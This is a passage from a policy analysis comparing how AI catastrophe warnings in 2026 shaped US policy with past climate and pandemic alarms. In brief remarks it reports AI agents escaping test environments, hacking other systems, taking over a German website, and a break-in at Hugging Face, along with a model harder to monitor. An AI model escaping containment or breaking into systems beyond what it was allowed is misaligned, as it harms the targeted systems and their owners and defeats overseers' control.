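On 29 September, two weeks after calling extinction a hoax, Trump brought nearly two dozen technology executives to the White House to sign an accord on AI safety. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, regular stress tests and outside evaluators, but isn't binding, according to Leong (2026) in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance used the occasion to praise working with companies instead of regulating them. The White House's *Fact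 Sheet* (2026) announced that the president had also ordered the government that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump meant the new term as praise, though it is close to the word campaigners use for the systems they most fear.

In early October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy (The American Bazaar, *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). By early December, the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The administration had publicly rejected the catastrophe frame, but it asked for much the same outside checks as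 people who accepted it.

### The election and three stronger bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue, but lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the subjects. Candidates had mostly campaigned on present harms, with exceptions such as Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, who said in September that AI development must slow down.

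*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits with AI's ranking in September, when it was only 22nd among voters' concerns. The analysis also found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done badly and those favouring safety rules had done well. That may have affected politicians more than the votes themselves did, because the industry's election spending now looked less threatening to anyone who sponsored a safety bill. But Democrats won so widely that year that some of those results would have been the same whatever the groups had spent.

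*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three substantial proposals made by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
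| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Federal approval before release | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

Any of them would meet the minimum test for serious governance, because someone outside the company could find out what a model can do and stop its release. The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. It would also let officials limit how fast a model's abilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. That provision addresses loss of control more directly than anything Congress discussed in 2023. The act's weakness is that, although the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once, most of the other measures would start only after 18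 months.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have suspended such laws for three years. Leaving those laws in force may have lost Republican support. Obernolte co-led the original FRONTIER Act but has not formally joined the new version. Any bill would also need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

Supporters of an outright ban were also adjusting. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The select committee also became more likely because Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had suggested it to his party's leaders in case they won.

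### What the incidents did and what the warnings did

In February, Congress had Sharma's warning but no incident, and few people outside the field noticed the warning. For several weeks before 8 September, Congress knew about the hack, but no warning had drawn national attention, and it did almost nothing. After 8 September, it had both an incident and a widely discussed warning. This suggests that each made the other more effective, but other things changed in the same fortnight. The Senate came back from recess, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than earlier models, and Reuters revealed that OpenAI had kept quiet about another incident, in which its agents took over a German website. Some members might have spoken up that month even if Coxon had kept his job.

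| Response | Step on the outcome scale | Under way before 8 September? | More closely tied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for hearings on the hack | 1: talk | Yes | Incidents |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 1: talk | Yes | Incidents, in the senators' letter |
| Sanders–Casar ban | 1: talk | Yes | Both |
| Proposed select committee | 1: talk | Unclear | Warnings |
| Super Intelligence Force | 2: new body | No | Unclear |
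| White House accord | 3: voluntary commitment | Partly, through the June order | Both |
| December bills | 1: talk | Partly, through the first FRONTIER Act | Both |

On the first check, the warnings can be credited with less than the headlines suggested, since much of what members promoted in September already existed. On the second, politicians cited the warnings to explain why the subject was urgent and the incidents to argue for a particular measure. The accord fits the risk better than many voluntary promises because it involves outside evaluators, but no one can force a company to act on their findings. It is too early to apply the fourth check to any of it.

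If news organisations had reported the same hacks in September without emphasising extinction, Hawley and Blumenthal would probably still have written their letter. It is much harder to imagine that Cruz and Thune would have worked on catastrophic risk, or that the president would have summoned executives to sign an accord. In Kingdon's terms, the alarm opened an agenda window, but Congress had no decision window because the Speaker controlled the House floor and members were leaving to campaign.

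California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate precautions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). By 10 September, the state had also enacted a law on independent auditors of AI products, with OpenAI's support. Legislators must have written it well before Coxon's post.

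On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. If the Commission goes ahead, it will be using powers it gained only in August, and the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models will have begun to move from the fourth step of the scale to the fifth. A prosecutor or regulator has to show that a company did something wrong, and a record of break-ins might establish that when a prediction about the end of the decade can't.

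## What decades of alarm did for climate policy

Nobody can yet tell whether the AI measures of autumn 2026 will last, but warnings about climate change have a much longer record. They reached American front pages in the summer of 1988, and later peaks of attention produced new laws and treaties in many countries. In the United States, however, the largest climate law came 34 years after that summer, passed without any Republican votes, and lost much of its content within three years.

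### A warning in a heat wave

James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate institute in New York, told a congressional committee about global warming in November 1987, but few reporters took notice. According to *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2025), a history from the American Institute of Physics, he then told Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that such a hearing might work better in hot weather, and they arranged one for 23 June 1988. By then much of the country was in drought, and Washington had a record temperature that day.

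Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, told senators that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, that he could link the warming to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence", and that heat waves were already becoming more likely. His famous figure of 99 percent was his confidence that the warming trend was real, not his confidence about its cause. The world had warmed by about 0.4°C compared with the average for 1950 to 1980, and he put the probability of that much warming by chance at about 1 percent. He also said that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect.

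The Associated Press put that last point in the first sentence of its report, which it republished for the thirtieth anniversary (AP, 2018). Other reporters wrote that Hansen was virtually certain the greenhouse effect had caused the drought. Twenty years later, Craig (2008) still wrote in Columbia University's magazine that Hansen had been 99 percent certain about pollution and had linked it to droughts.

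American newspapers published ten times as many articles on global warming in 1988 as in 1987, according to AIP. In September 1988, 58 percent of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect, up from 38 percent in 1981. Members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills, and George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised international action.

Hansen had given much the same warning seven months earlier, so the weather probably made the difference. The drought was the focusing event, and Hansen told people what it might mean. AI followed a similar pattern in 2026, with a break-in and then a resignation. But Hansen spoke mainly about hot summers that "the average person" would notice, rather than a distant catastrophe, and the press turned this into a danger to farmers and owners of beach houses.

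### A panel, a treaty and a vote of 95 to 0

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later in 1988, partly as a way to put off a decision on climate policy. Skodvin shows in *Origin and Design* that the World Meteorological Organization had already called for such a panel in May 1987, 13 months before Hansen spoke. Scientists at a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, had raised the alarm, but the US Department of Energy rejected their report because government officials had not prepared it. American agencies disagreed about what to do and compromised on a panel of governments. Skodvin thinks one likely motive was to control any discussion of cutting emissions. EDF, an American environmental group, recalls that the head of the UN's environment programme had been pressing Washington for action and that officials settled on a scientific panel as a first step.

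There is a better case that the summer of 1988 helped bring about the treaty that followed. A literature review on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, lists that summer's heat wave among the causes of the early climate agreements, along with a small group of activist scientists and wider concern about problems such as the ozone hole. In May 1992, governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The treaty called for every member to adopt policies to limit emissions but set no binding cuts. In 1995, its members agreed to negotiate binding limits for rich countries only and to finish by their December 1997 meeting in Kyoto.

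Before negotiators met in Kyoto, the US Senate resolved in *S. Res. 98* (1997) that the United States should not sign any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting limits for developing countries over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour and none against, with five senators not voting. The resolution had no legal force, but the vote made clear to President Clinton that a treaty like Kyoto had no chance of Senate approval. His government signed the Kyoto Protocol but never submitted it to the Senate.

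The resolution does not deny that the climate is warming, and it describes exempting China, India and others as "inconsistent with the need for global action on climate change". Senators of both parties could accept the warning and still reject the cost, as Governor Newsom did with California's first AI bill. The argument about China also appears in debates about AI, but it was stronger in 1997 because the proposed treaty did exempt China.

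Alarm about the ozone layer produced a binding treaty much faster than alarm about warming did. British scientists announced a hole over Antarctica in 1985, television showed coloured maps of it, and by 1987 governments had agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals responsible. Manufacturers at first denied the danger, as oil companies later did with warming. But only a few companies made these chemicals, and they could develop substitutes, whereas nearly every part of the economy burned fossil fuels. The difference fits Kingdon's point that attention lasts when policymakers know a workable solution exists.

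### What later peaks of attention left behind

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, and American press attention to the climate reached a record high. It fell almost as quickly during 2008, as the issue-attention cycle would predict, and people had other worries in a recession. California had already passed a law limiting its emissions. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 went further, with legally binding national limits and an independent committee to check progress, and hardly any members of Parliament voted against it. The US House narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. That December, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its "endangerment finding", the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles.

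In 2019, millions of pupils and their supporters joined school strikes over climate change. Britain tightened its target to net-zero emissions by 2050 that summer, and the European Union made a similar goal legally binding in 2021. The protests influenced American law less directly, through the programmes of Democratic candidates in 2020.

The result was the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022. Environmental activists called it the largest climate spending bill on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden’s legislative legacy undercut by Trump repeal of IRA climate measures*. Its sponsors left the word "climate" out of its name, and it relied on tax credits instead of limits on emissions, so neither alarming framing nor strict requirements can explain the later repeal of its climate measures under Trump.

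Republicans repealed much of the Inflation Reduction Act in July 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), new wind and solar plants qualify for the main electricity credits only if construction began before 5 July 2026 or they start producing power before 2028. Other zero-emission plants have until 2033 to begin construction, and the credit for existing nuclear plants is almost unchanged. The cost of the credit for manufacturing clean-energy parts will fall by about half. A companion paper from the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress also abolished three credits for electric vehicles. C2ES's *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025) cites a projection that the repeal will raise American emissions in 2035 by 470 million tons, or 7 percent. American Action Forum's *Evaluating the OBBBA’s Energy Provisions*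 estimates that the energy changes will bring the government about $499 billion over ten years, which gave Republicans a reason for the repeal unrelated to climate science.

President Trump then moved to undo the older measures. His memorandum of 7 January 2026 ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026), including the 1992 convention and the IPCC (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*). The American exit from the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets, took effect on 27 January, and the exit from the convention is due in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). In February, the EPA revoked the endangerment finding for vehicles. Chemnick (2026) reports in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* that the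 agency was expected to apply the same reasoning to power plants.

| Response | Step on the outcome scale | Under way before the peak of attention? | Does it fit the risk? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 1988 | 2: new body | Yes, from May 1987 | Informs governments but can't restrain them | Yes, though the US is leaving |
| UN convention, 1992 | 4: binding rule, with weak duties | Partly, through scientists' calls since 1985 | Weakly: no binding cuts | Yes, though the US is leaving |
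| British Climate Change Act, 2008 | 5: enforced and lasting | Partly, through an existing campaign | Yes: limits on emissions | Yes, though the Conservatives promised in 2025 to repeal it |
| US endangerment finding, 2009 | 4: binding rule | Yes, after a 2007 Supreme Court ruling | Yes: allowed limits on emissions | Revoked for vehicles after 16 years |
| US climate law, 2022 | 4: binding rule, mostly subsidies | Partly, through older tax credits | Partly: cheaper clean energy, no limits | Much of it repealed within three years |

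The second check barely separates these cases, because officials mentioned the danger in nearly all of them. But they usually cited scientific reports, which would have existed without the headlines. If newspapers had covered the same research without alarm, the IPCC would almost certainly exist anyway. The British act is harder to imagine without alarm, since its supporters needed a great many politicians to want it in the same two years.

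The overall result is some progress, but far less than the goal requires. In *UN projections say world is losing ground*, Borenstein (2026) reports that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, against an international goal of less than 2°C. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, UN projections were between 3 and 3.5°C. Much of the improvement came from cheaper solar power, but German and Chinese subsidies helped lower its price.

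### What coverage did to public opinion

Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) is the best-known study of how American newspapers covered climate science. They examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading papers published between 1988 and 2002. In about 53 percent, reporters applied a rule of balance meant for political disputes, giving roughly equal attention to the view that humans were warming the planet and the view that natural variation could explain the warming, although scientists had largely settled on the first. Another 35 percent presented both views but emphasised the human contribution.

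A content analysis can't show whether this false balance caused American doubts, because it doesn't measure what readers came to believe. The timing also weakens that explanation, since most American outlets had dropped the false balance by 2005 and 2006, according to a later study that AIP cites, but the gap between the parties kept growing.

The partisan gap on global warming had opened by the late 1990s. In the last three months of 1997, around the Kyoto conference, American television ran more than 200 stories on global warming, up from about a dozen in the previous three months. Only about a tenth of the news items expressed any doubt that warming was under way. Overall opinion barely moved, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved further apart.

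In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins studied what moves public opinion. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of Americans' concern from 2002 to 2010, and compared it with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, campaigning, the economy and what politicians said and did. Extreme weather had no detectable effect on national concern, and scientific information had little. Politicians and the economy had the strongest effects. More media coverage went with more concern, but coverage itself depended largely on politicians and the economy. With only 36 quarters of data and many possible causes, the study can't rank those causes precisely, but it gives reason to doubt that a disaster will change minds by itself.

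Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined the role of politicians more closely in *Party Cues in the News* (2021). They used software to code a large collection of climate news, compared changes in its content with changes in polls, and ran an experiment. Democratic politicians appeared often in the coverage and took a clear position, while Republicans' early messages were fewer and more mixed. The results suggest that Republican voters became more sceptical partly by reacting against Democrats, even before their own leaders took a consistent position. AIP puts more weight on conservative leaders and think tanks, which turned against environmentalism around 1992. Both causes could have operated together, and neither depends on readers finding the warnings too frightening.

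### Whether fear makes people give up

In "Fear Won't Do It" (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole argued against frightening people about climate change. They used interviews, group discussions and questionnaires in Britain to learn how people responded to images of it. Dramatic images caught people's attention and made the problem seem important, but also left many feeling that it was remote or that they could do nothing about it. The samples were small, and the research mostly recorded what people said about the images, not what they did later. According to AIP, a 2013 study found a similar trade-off, in which pictures of wind farms and solar panels made people feel more able to act but no more concerned.

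Later research suggests that fear works better than the title of O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole's article implies. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. They found that frightening messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and that the effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do. They found no conditions under which fear backfired. But most of the studies concerned health, where people can respond by getting a vaccine or quitting smoking, and individuals have no comparable remedy for climate change or a rogue AI.

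A 2024 experiment led by Madalina Vlasceanu tested 11 kinds of climate message on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased sharing of climate information on social media the most. None of the 11 increased the effort people put into a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several reduced it. The spread of Jacob Coxon's post fits the finding about sharing. Campaigners can reasonably conclude that fear can spread a message but needs a specific, believable remedy alongside it.

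### How far the comparison with AI holds

Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters in May 2023 that AI might be a more urgent threat than climate change, and that climate change at least had an obvious remedy, which was to stop burning carbon. That October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* that governments should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change and might start with a body like the IPCC. Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt and others proposed such a panel in the *Financial Times* the same month.

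When Hansen warned about warming in 1988, he had a century of thermometer readings to draw on. The damage has grown slowly and scientists can measure it, so scepticism gradually became harder to defend. People who warn of AI catastrophe can cite incidents and test results, but there is no agreed way to measure how close these bring anyone to losing control. The lesson about false balance therefore doesn't carry over directly. Experts do disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, and a reporter who left out the sceptics would misrepresent the field. The slow pace of warming also gave climate campaigners time to recover from defeats in 1997 and 2010. People who share Coxon's fear about the end of this decade can't count on having time for repeated attempts.

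In 1989, large oil and car companies and others founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars over the next decade casting doubt on climate science. By about 2000, American electric utilities had stopped openly denying the science and argued instead that regulation would cost too much, while other companies preferred voluntary action. AI companies began more or less where the utilities ended up, and the heads of the leading ones have signed warnings about their own products. Campaigners for AI rules can therefore learn more from the fight over cost than from the fight over denial. The fossil-fuel industry won the fight over cost in the Senate without needing anyone to doubt the science.

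Scientific advice on AI has made a faster start than it did on climate. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, got hardly any newspaper coverage, and the panel took years to become the authority that reporters relied on. The International AI Safety Report is younger and covers a less settled subject, but governments don't have to approve its text line by line, which may be an advantage. Governments pay attention to a panel that belongs to them, but they can also slow it down. In October 2026, they failed for the sixth time to agree when the IPCC should publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting.

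The most important factor may be whether a law passes before the parties split over the issue. In the United States, climate change gained attention in 1988, the parties had split by the late 1990s, and the main climate law passed in 2022, when only one party would vote for it. Britain passed its main law while the parties still agreed, and it has lasted much longer. With AI, the European Union, California and New York passed binding rules within about three years of the 2023 warnings, before opinion had divided much. Liberals and conservatives have since moved apart on AI, but far less than on climate. Unlike the 2022 climate law, a federal AI law passed before Trump leaves office in 2029 would need some Republican support, which would also make it harder for a later Congress to repeal.

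## Pandemic scares and the preparation that followed

Pandemics are a closer match than climate change for the AI catastrophe that scientists and executives warned of in 2023, because a pandemic can start within weeks while climate change does its damage over decades. The 2023 warning also ranked AI catastrophe alongside pandemics. Governments have acted on pandemic warnings before a disaster. The United States did so in 1976, when no pandemic came, and in 2005, when its preparations proved useful against other viruses. Congress provided money within months both times, but much of each effort later shrank.

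### Panic and neglect

Public health writers call this pattern "panic and neglect", a phrase in the title of the World Bank's *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017). According to Donor Tracker, a website that follows aid spending, governments respond to a new disease by rushing out emergency money and promising to build lasting defences. Once the threat has passed, the promises tend to fade and nobody maintains the new structures properly.

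A good example is the Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme, through which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) pays state and local health departments to prepare for emergencies. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* traces its funding to the scare after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters, when Congress passed a bioterrorism law almost unanimously. The programme received $918 million in 2003 and $735 million in 2023, which Trust for America's Health (2024), a research and advocacy group, calculates as a loss of about half after inflation. Funding fell by only a fifth in dollars, so inflation accounts for more of the loss than budget cuts do. Congress provided $735 million again for 2026, according to *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026).

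Other programmes shrank too. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) estimated that total federal spending on health security would fall by almost $800 million in 2017, to $12.9 billion, after a decade in which funding for many programmes had already fallen.

An agency can also weaken while its budget holds steady. Congress rejected President Trump's proposal to cut the CDC's funding by about half and kept it roughly flat for 2026. But the Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) reports that by May the agency had lost about 3,600 staff, or 28 percent of its workforce, in less than two years. The group campaigns for higher spending, so it has a reason to emphasise losses, though the budget figures are public.

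International aid fits the pattern less well. *Follow the money* counts more than $165 billion that donors paid out for preparedness and related work between 2016 and 2022, and finds that the funding was fairly steady. However, the period begins just after the West African Ebola epidemic and ends during Covid-19, so it may be too short to include a long spell of neglect.

### 1976: a vaccine without a pandemic

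On 13 February 1976, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne warned in the *New York Times* that a flu pandemic might be imminent. As he recalls in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, he learned the same day that soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, had caught what looked like swine flu. The virus, which resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, infected about 230 soldiers and killed one.

*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account of what followed. The CDC's advisers noted that almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to the virus, and that for once there was time to make a vaccine before the flu season. They had to decide quickly, because manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. The CDC proposed offering the vaccine to the whole population, arguing in a memo that the government "can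 tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

The CDC had played down 1918 and compared the threat with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968. A member of the health secretary's staff then wrote to the White House and brought up 1918 anyway. President Gerald Ford announced the campaign with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the famous inventors of polio vaccines, and Congress funded it.

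News coverage of the campaign went badly almost from the start. Newspapers gave its cost as $1.9 billion, the size of the whole spending bill, when it was actually $137 million. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them from lawsuits, which made people suspect something was wrong with it. When three elderly people died after getting shots at the same clinic, the reporting became so sensational that the newsreader Walter Cronkite rebuked his colleagues on air. Investigators found no link between the deaths and the vaccine.

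By December, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine and the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix. Doctors had also begun to find cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, among the vaccinated. Because there was no pandemic to justify even a small risk, officials stopped the campaign on 16 December. Four days later, the *New York Times* ran an opinion piece titled "Swine Flu Fiasco".

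Sencer and Millar conclude that the government was wise to put protecting the public first. They are hardly neutral, since David Sencer was the CDC director who lost his job over the campaign. But they concede that the decision to start vaccinating is open to serious question. One adviser had suggested making and storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared. Sencer's side feared that flu would then spread faster than anyone could vaccinate against it. In hindsight the adviser was right, because storing the vaccine would have let the government act on the warning without staking its credibility on a pandemic arriving.

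### 2005: bird flu and $7.1 billion

The next big alarm concerned H5N1, a bird flu that first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997. *Pandemic Influenza* (Lister, 2005) reported that by November 2005 the latest outbreaks had infected more than 120 people and killed more than 60 of them, and it compared the virus's severity with that of the 1918 flu. Almost all of those infected had caught it from poultry, but experts feared it might begin to spread easily between people. The press took up the warning well before the White House announced a plan. In June 2005, the *New York Times* published an article by two senators, Barack Obama and Richard Lugar, on stopping a pandemic, and in July an editorial said that one might be due.

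On 1 November 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion in emergency money. A U.S. Senate subcommittee held a hearing the next day. Congress had provided $6.1 billion by the end of the 2006 budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007). Congress has not responded to any AI warning on a comparable scale.

*Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* (Iskander, Strikas and colleagues, 2013) describes the lasting results of the money. The government began buying enough antiviral drugs to treat a quarter of the population, stockpiled H5N1 vaccine, and gave states $550 million to prepare. In 2006, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary market. By 2008, 89 percent of the local health departments that answered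 a survey had written or updated a pandemic flu plan within the past year.

H5N1 has still not caused a pandemic, though McKillop and colleagues note that it killed an American for the first time in January 2025. This makes it hard to call the 2005 warning right or wrong. Bush avoided Ford's predicament because he paid for stockpiles, factories and plans. These did not require healthy people to take a risk, and nobody had to admit an error when no pandemic came.

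### 2009: a pandemic milder than expected

A different flu virus, H1N1, emerged in Mexico and the United States in the spring of 2009 and soon dominated the news. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. Governments ordered millions of doses of vaccine, but many arrived after infections had peaked, and several countries had large unused stocks.

Iskander and colleagues, who mostly worked at the CDC, say that the planning since 2005 had a "direct and obvious effect" on the American response. They were judging their own agency, and the late vaccine shows the limits of that planning. Still, officials had guidelines ready on who should get scarce vaccine first, and laboratories had tests that could identify a new virus within hours instead of weeks.

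The pandemic killed about 12,500 Americans, around 90 percent of them under 65, but many people had expected something like 1918, partly because health officials use "pandemic" to describe how far a disease has spread, while the public takes the word to describe how deadly it is. In June 2010, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger and hiding its advisers' links to drug companies. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, but criticised the organisation for keeping the advisers' names secret.

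### Covid-19 and an agreement nobody can sign

In 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank had set up, warned that the world was not ready for a deadly pandemic. A year later it described a "collective failure" to take preparedness seriously, according to Research Professional News' *Pandemic panel calls out ‘collective failure’ over global response to Covid-19*. The American government, for example, had given out about 85 million protective masks from its stockpile in 2009 and had never fully replaced them.

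Although the bird flu alarm of 2005 had not left the country with a full stockpile of supplies, it had led Congress to found BARDA, an agency that could spend money on vaccines quickly. BARDA later helped pay for several of the Covid-19 vaccines that companies produced in record time.

Covid-19 killed millions of people and put pandemics on the political agenda without any need for warnings, but political interest faded quickly. The Independent Panel, which had reviewed the global response, complained in *No time to gamble* (2024) that leaders had "too often looked the other way" since its main report in 2021.

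WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It is meant to be legally binding, but countries can't sign it until members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return would get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them.

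Each side fears having to give up its part of the bargain first. African governments want countries or regions to keep the samples and data, and want manufacturers to sign a contract before they get access, as Cullinan (2026) explains in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. The European Union's proposal also uses binding contracts, but it differs on where the material should be held and when a company's obligations begin, according to Buder (2026) in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. On 22 May 2026, governments gave themselves another year to negotiate.

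A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with reports of considerable progress but no agreement. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that negotiators will meet again in January, February and March, and hope to finish by the World Health Assembly in May 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began.

The United States will not be part of the WHO pandemic agreement. In January 2025, Trump told American negotiators to leave the talks and announced the country's withdrawal from the WHO, which took effect a year later. Many of the largest vaccine makers have headquarters or important factories in the United States, so even if the agreement is finished, poorer countries may find it hard to get the doses they want.

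### Whether a false alarm destroys credibility

People who warn about AI have reason to worry about what happened in 1976, when a feared swine flu pandemic never came. If they predict a catastrophe that doesn't happen, the public may ignore the next warning.

Most research on this effect concerns the weather, where warnings are frequent enough to compare. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. By contrast, a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned people in South Carolina whom officials had told to evacuate before two hurricanes that then struck elsewhere, and found that the first false alarm had little influence on their response to the second. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published an experiment in 2015 in which false alarms made participants somewhat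 less willing to follow advice. Participants trusted a forecast more, and made better decisions, when it included a probability.

These results suggest that repeated false alarms do some harm and that a single one usually does little. They also suggest that a warning stays more credible if it admits uncertainty. If nothing happens, a forecast of "a one in ten chance within a decade" can still look reasonable, while a forecast of catastrophe "by the end of the decade" will look wrong once the decade ends. But nobody can check probabilities for AI catastrophe against thousands of past cases, as weather forecasters can for storms.

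The evidence on 1976 is mixed. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* says that the campaign had lasting effects on public willingness to get vaccinated and confidence in officials, but it mentions this as background and does not test it. Iskander and colleagues describe a federal flu vaccination programme that planned to buy 8 to 9 million doses but bought only 3.4 million in its first year and 2.4 million in its second. Many of these went unused, and the programme ended after 1980. They blame tight budgets, though distrust may have contributed.

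However, the 1976 swine flu fiasco also led directly to the first American pandemic plan, in 1978. Congress funded pandemic preparation generously in 2005, when members old enough to remember Ford's vaccination campaign were still in office. In 2009, about 27 percent of Americans got the new swine flu vaccine, compared with roughly 21 percent in 1976. The 2009 campaign lasted longer and the disease was actually spreading, but the higher rate is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the public had stopped listening to warnings.

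The 2009 pandemic seems to have done more damage to trust, at least in Europe. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, a Swiss study, describes a "crisis of public trust" in both the competence and the motives of the institutions in charge. The pandemic was real, so this was a different problem from a false alarm. People were angry because they suspected that someone had profited from their fear. Critics also accuse AI companies of profiting from fear, and that accusation could harm the companies more than a failed prediction.

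False alarms may also affect officials more than the public. Sencer's successors knew that he had lost his job for acting on a warning. Some observers thought the criticism the WHO received in 2010 made it slower to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014, although staff cuts and pressure from the affected countries could also explain the delay.

### Acting early and making it last

| Response | Step on the outcome scale | Under way before the alarm? | Did officials cite the warning? | Did it fit the risk? | Did it last? |
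|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccination campaign, 1976 | 4: binding law, mostly spending | No | Yes | Yes, if the virus had spread | Stopped after ten weeks |
| US bird flu programme, 2005–06 | 4: binding law, mostly spending, with a new body | Partly, through plans since 1978 | Yes | Yes, and also useful against other viruses | BARDA did; stocks and state funding less so |
| Vaccine orders, 2009 | 4: binding contracts | Partly, through the 2005 programme | Yes | Yes, but many doses came late | Ended with the pandemic |
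| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Below 4 until countries can sign | Partly, through older health rules | Yes, after the disaster | Partly: better sharing, if members comply | Too early to say; the US has left |

American officials acted early in 1976 and 2005 partly because they could cite the 1918 pandemic. The 1976 outbreak at Fort Dix was tiny, but people could imagine how bad it might get, and Ford announced a national vaccination programme about six weeks later. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also stopped short of a disaster, but AI has never had an equivalent of 1918, so legislators could more easily treat the break-in as a laboratory accident.

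A warning about flu also has a familiar remedy, which requires public spending rather than restrictions on an industry. Drug companies gained from both programmes. Developers of frontier AI would have to pay for audits and might have to delay products, so they have a reason to resist that vaccine makers lacked. A bill to fund evaluators, secure laboratories and emergency plans would be closer to what Congress did in 2005 and might pass more easily than a licensing law, but it would not by itself give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model.

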